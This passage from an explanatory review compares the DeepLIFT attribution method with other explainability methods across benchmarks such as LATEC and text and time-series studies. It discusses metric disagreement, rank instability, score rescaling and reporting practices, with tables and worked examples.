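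MambaLIFT also lacks the speed that made DeepLIFT attractive. It took 8.7 seconds per image on VMamba-T, or 3.2 seconds when it processed the four references together, compared with 0.19 for IG and 0.06 for MambaLRP. Much of the difference comes from MambaLIFT's higher-precision arithmetic, so a faster implementation may be possible. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its two networks have a single memory value per channel and no output gate. Networks with larger memories or output gates would be a harder test of the product rules.

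## Do rankings agree across datasets, metrics and studies?

DeepLIFT ranked fourth of 17 methods for faithfulness on images, fifth of 17 on medical volumes and third of 14 on point clouds in the largest benchmark that includes it. For stability, it ranked eleventh, seventh and joint eleventh, respectively. These rankings look fairly consistent, but the metrics behind them often disagree, and several other methods were so close to DeepLIFT that using a few different metrics could have changed the order.

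### DeepLIFT in the LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, introduced LATEC, which compares 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics. It covers three types of data, with three datasets and three networks for each:

- **Images:** ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial photographs.
- **Volumes:** three-dimensional medical scans of adrenal glands, other organs and blood vessels.
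- **Point clouds:** sets of points that trace the surfaces of faces and objects.

One of the three networks for each data type is a transformer. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability, and three measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (IG) used a reference of zero, and every method kept only its positive scores.

Klein and colleagues scored 50 inputs for each of 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric. For each data type, they averaged the median scores over datasets and networks, then ranked the methods on every metric. They ranked 17 methods for images and volumes and 14 for point clouds. The table shows the mean of those ranks, so lower is better.

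| Method | Faithfulness: images | Faithfulness: volumes | Faithfulness: point clouds | Stability: images | Stability: volumes | Stability: point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
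| Saliency | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |

DeepSHAP was the most faithful method on images, where it beat DeepLIFT on nine of the eleven metrics. DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on nine metrics for volumes and eight for point clouds. Averaging over references therefore helped on images but not on the other two types of data.

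Klein and colleagues recommend GradientSHAP as a starting point because it ranked near the top for both faithfulness and stability. It did so on images and volumes, but ranked in the middle for both on point clouds.

In the volume results, three of the faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, which is mostly the order in which the table lists them. This could happen if the scores were tied or missing and the software ranked the methods by position. The problem particularly affects DeepLIFT, which ranks 13th on all three metrics. Without these metrics, its mean rank improves from 7.2 to 5.0, which moves it from fifth place to first, just ahead of GradientSHAP at 5.5.

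The point-cloud ranking also calls for caution, because LIME came first for faithfulness with only ten samples, far too few to score 1,024 points separately. LIME and KernelSHAP also used ten samples on images, where they came last. Klein and colleagues advise against both methods for high-dimensional data, but more samples might have changed the result.

### How often do the metrics disagree?

On images, DeepLIFT ranked second on deletion but 14th on ROAD. Both tests remove the top-scored pixels, but deletion replaces them with a fixed value, while ROAD estimates them from their neighbors. IG similarly ranked first on deletion and 12th on ROAD. A match between the fill value and the zero reference may have improved both methods' deletion ranks. This can't fully explain their ranks, because pixel flipping also uses a fixed fill value, and IG ranked only tenth on it.

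The stability metrics disagreed even more. DeepLIFT ranked second and third on two metrics based on the absolute change in the scores, but 13th on all three relative measures. One likely reason is that its maps are concentrated on few pixels. If a concentrated map has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) of 1, a spread-out map has a length of 10, and a small change in the input moves each by 0.5, the relative change is 50% for the first map and 5% for the second.

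Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than expected by chance. They ran it on all nine combinations of image dataset and network. The table shows the share of combinations in which a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks.

| Method | Faithfulness metrics | Stability metrics |
|---|---|---|
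| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 0.00 | 0.33 |

For DeepLIFT, the faithfulness metrics passed the agreement test in two of the nine combinations, and the stability metrics passed in none. A test on six or eleven ranks can easily miss moderate agreement, so these results don't prove that DeepLIFT's ranks were random. But a study that used only one or two of these metrics could have ranked DeepLIFT almost anywhere.

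Klein and colleagues found about the same amount of disagreement for every image dataset and network. They trace part of it to metrics that resemble the methods they evaluate. Occlusion, for example, covers whole regions and did better on a metric that removes regions than on metrics that remove a few pixels at a time.

### Does the rank carry over to other data and networks?

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks of the same data type, but not from one data type to another. DeepLIFT's mean faithfulness ranks were 9, 8 and 8 on the three image datasets and 8, 7 and 7 on the point clouds. Its ranks varied more on volumes, from 5 for organs and 6 for adrenal glands to 10 for blood vessels, which is a considerable difference given standard errors of about 1.

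The steady values on images are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose each of a method's eleven ranks were a random number from 1 to 17. Its mean rank would be 9 on average, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{11}}\sqrt{\frac{17^2-1}{12}}\approx1.5.$$

It would therefore usually fall between 7.5 and 10.5 on every dataset, as DeepLIFT's did. Evidence that a ranking carries over would be stronger if DeepLIFT kept the same rank on each metric separately.

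On images, DeepLIFT also ranked lower on the transformer than on the convolutional networks, mostly because it was compared with more methods. It ranked seventh of 14 on the convolutional networks and tied for 11th of 17 on the transformer. Three of the methods ahead of it on the transformer use attention, so they don't work on the convolutional networks. Without those three, it would have tied for eighth of 14.

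In *DeepFaith*, Guo and colleagues found the opposite on retinal scans, with DeepLIFT ranking highest on the transformer, but they used a different set of methods and metrics.

### Small differences can reorder the ranking

Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation, which can be misleading when several methods are nearly tied. In an invented example, four methods have faithfulness scores, each with a standard error of 0.02, and are scored again on a second sample of test images from the same source.

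| Method | First sample | Rank | Second sample | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| B | 0.79 | 2 | 0.78 | 3 |
| C | 0.78 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 0.41 | 4 |

No score changed by more than one standard error, and both samples support the same conclusion: A, B and C are about equally good, and D is much worse. But the rank correlation is only

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6(1+1+4+0)}{4\times15}=0.4,$$

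where $d_i$ is the change in a method's rank and $n$ is the number of methods. If A, B and C are truly tied, each of their six possible orders is equally likely, and the correlation ranges from 0.2 to 1 with an average of 0.6. Without D, the average would be 0. Adding one very weak method can therefore make rankings look reproducible even when the order of the good methods is pure chance.

The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.997, but D's low score dominates it, so it would stay high even if A, B and C really had changed order. It's safer to report the scores with their standard errors and treat A, B and C as tied.

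In LATEC's image results, seven methods, including DeepLIFT, have mean faithfulness ranks between 7.1 and 8.0. This range is smaller than DeepLIFT's standard error of about 1, so DeepLIFT, in fourth place, is effectively tied with the other six. LIME and KernelSHAP are far behind.

### Text from new domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested transfer directly by keeping the network fixed and changing the data. They trained BERT on one set of reviews at a time, then tested each network on new reviews from the same source and on reviews from two other sources. The datasets were SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp, with two classes each, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, with three classes each.

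The comparison covered DeepLIFT, IG, gradient × input, attention and scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients). DeepLIFT and IG both used a zero word vector as the reference. The table shows each network's average result over its three test sets, where higher is better.

| Training data | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: DeepLIFT | Sufficiency: IG | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness: IG |
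|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| IMDB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Yelp | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Amazon music | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Amazon pantry | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Amazon instruments | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

DeepLIFT's rank depended more on which text a network was trained on than on which reviews it was tested on, even among networks of the same kind. For the networks trained on SST, IMDB and Yelp, DeepLIFT beat random scores on every test set and never did worse than IG on sufficiency. For the pantry network, it did worse than random scores and every other method on all three test sets, by both metrics.

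The number of classes can't fully explain this, because DeepLIFT did better on the instruments network, which also had three classes. Scaled attention ranked first in all 36 comparisons, so a large enough lead did hold across them.

Raw scores can also rise on unfamiliar text without the attributions getting better. When Chrysostomou and Aletras tested their IMDB-trained network on SST, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.33, but the random baseline rose from 0.16 to 0.27, so DeepLIFT's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. They recommend judging a method by its margin over the random baseline.

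*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same six dataset pairs and found that scaled attention and DeepLIFT did better than the other methods. It also introduced REGEX, a training procedure designed to make a network more robust and its explanations more faithful. REGEX improved the scores of all five attribution methods in most settings. But scores from different networks may not be comparable, because each network may have a different best possible score.

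### Can we compare scores from different networks?

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that even perfect attributions can get different scores on different models. They use two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

Both outputs are 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, for an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.90. The second score is higher only because $f_2$ relies mainly on one input.

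Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score using the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce on that input:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

(The paper's equation subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the minimum.) Both models now get a score of 1.

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders of $N$ features. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders. The search took about a minute for a 100-word example on BERT. Keeping five partial orders was enough on most datasets, but news articles needed 1,000.

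One study tested DeepLIFT, IG, LIME, KernelSHAP and four other methods on 12 language models and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after rescaling. This is the number of pairs of ranked items that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs.

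| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rescaling usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept the same order. Comparing DeepLIFT and IG on one model is therefore fairly safe without rescaling, but claiming that DeepLIFT is more faithful on one model than on another requires rescaled scores.

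Rescaling can still change the ranking of methods because it changes how much each input counts in the average. In an invented example, possible scores range from 0 to 0.2 on one text and from 0 to 1 on another. Method A scores 0.2 on the first text and 0.5 on the second, while method B scores 0.1 and 0.65. B has the higher raw average (0.375 against 0.35), but A has the higher rescaled average (0.75 against 0.575).

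Rescaling corrects for the range of possible scores, but not for other weaknesses of removal tests, such as the unfamiliar inputs that removing words creates. Edin and colleagues list *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* and Chrysostomou and Aletras's study among eleven papers that compared unrescaled scores across models. REGEX may well make attributions more faithful, but its higher scores could also come from a change in how many words the network relies on.

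### Time series

On time series, the choice of network mattered more than the choice of attribution method. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested Captum's versions of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, IG, GradientSHAP, saliency, SmoothGrad and four perturbation methods on synthetic data.

Each synthetic example had 50 features measured at 50 points in time. The researchers marked the class by raising or lowering the values in a known block, for instance by 1. They created 70 datasets by varying the block's position and size and the random process that generated the data. They trained two kinds of LSTM, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

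They replaced the top-scored values with new draws from the process that generated the data, so that the replacements would look natural. They measured the drop in accuracy and how well the scores matched the known block.

Ismail and colleagues found no clear differences between the methods in precision or recall, measured against the features known to matter. Most methods identified the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly every feature at those steps, including irrelevant ones. On the LSTM, replacing the top-scored values did not clearly lower accuracy more than replacing random ones. The methods with the steepest accuracy drops often had the lowest precision and recall, so ranking methods by accuracy drop could contradict ranking them by precision and recall.

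Scoring in two steps improved the attribution maps. The first step masks each time step and measures how much the map changes. The second does the same for each feature at the important time steps. The final score is the product of the two results. This procedure works with any of the methods, so a study that uses it can't be directly compared with one that uses the original scores.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later used the same benchmark and did find a difference between methods. IG, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP performed best on the temporal convolutional network. Transformers had the worst attributions overall.

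### Why are published ranks hard to pool?

Averaging DeepLIFT's rank over all published studies would combine results that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that define an attribution: how to represent missing features, which reference to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to pass back through the network. Studies often differ in several of these choices at once.

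- **Different methods share a name.** "DeepLIFT" can mean Rescale or RevealCancel, and software packages handle steps such as max pooling differently.
- **References differ.** Klein and colleagues used zero for DeepLIFT, while Edin and colleagues used a mask token, which they also used as the fill in their removal tests.
- **Metrics share a name too.** For Chrysostomou and Aletras, sufficiency measures how well the top-scored words preserve the prediction, and higher is better. For Edin and colleagues, it measures the effect of removing the lowest-scored words first, and lower is better. In LATEC, it measures how often inputs with similar attribution maps get the same predicted class.
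- **Some competitors get more tuning.** LATEC gave LIME and KernelSHAP ten samples each, while *Playing the Network Backward* tried 544 settings for its own main method and one for DeepLIFT.
- **The list of methods varies.** Agarwal and colleagues included six methods in OpenXAI but not DeepLIFT, so their benchmark can't show where it would rank. Adding several similar methods that all beat DeepLIFT also lowers its rank, even if its score stays the same.
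- **Researchers often test their own method.** Shrikumar and colleagues did so with DeepLIFT, as did Guo and colleagues with DeepFaith. This doesn't make their results wrong, but researchers usually know best how to set up the method they invented.

For others to combine a study's results with their own, the study would need to report which DeepLIFT rule, software version and reference input it used, and which output it explained. It would also need to report whether it kept the signs of the attribution scores, how it filled in removed features, and how many settings and samples it gave each method. It would need to include results for random scores on every dataset and, when comparing networks, the best and worst possible results for each network.

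The most useful result for a study to report would be the difference between DeepLIFT and each competing method on the same inputs, with a standard error, separately for each metric and network. Adding a new method to the comparison could change DeepLIFT's rank but not its measured difference from Integrated Gradients. Researchers could then combine that difference across studies that used the same metric and similar settings, even if the other methods compared were different.
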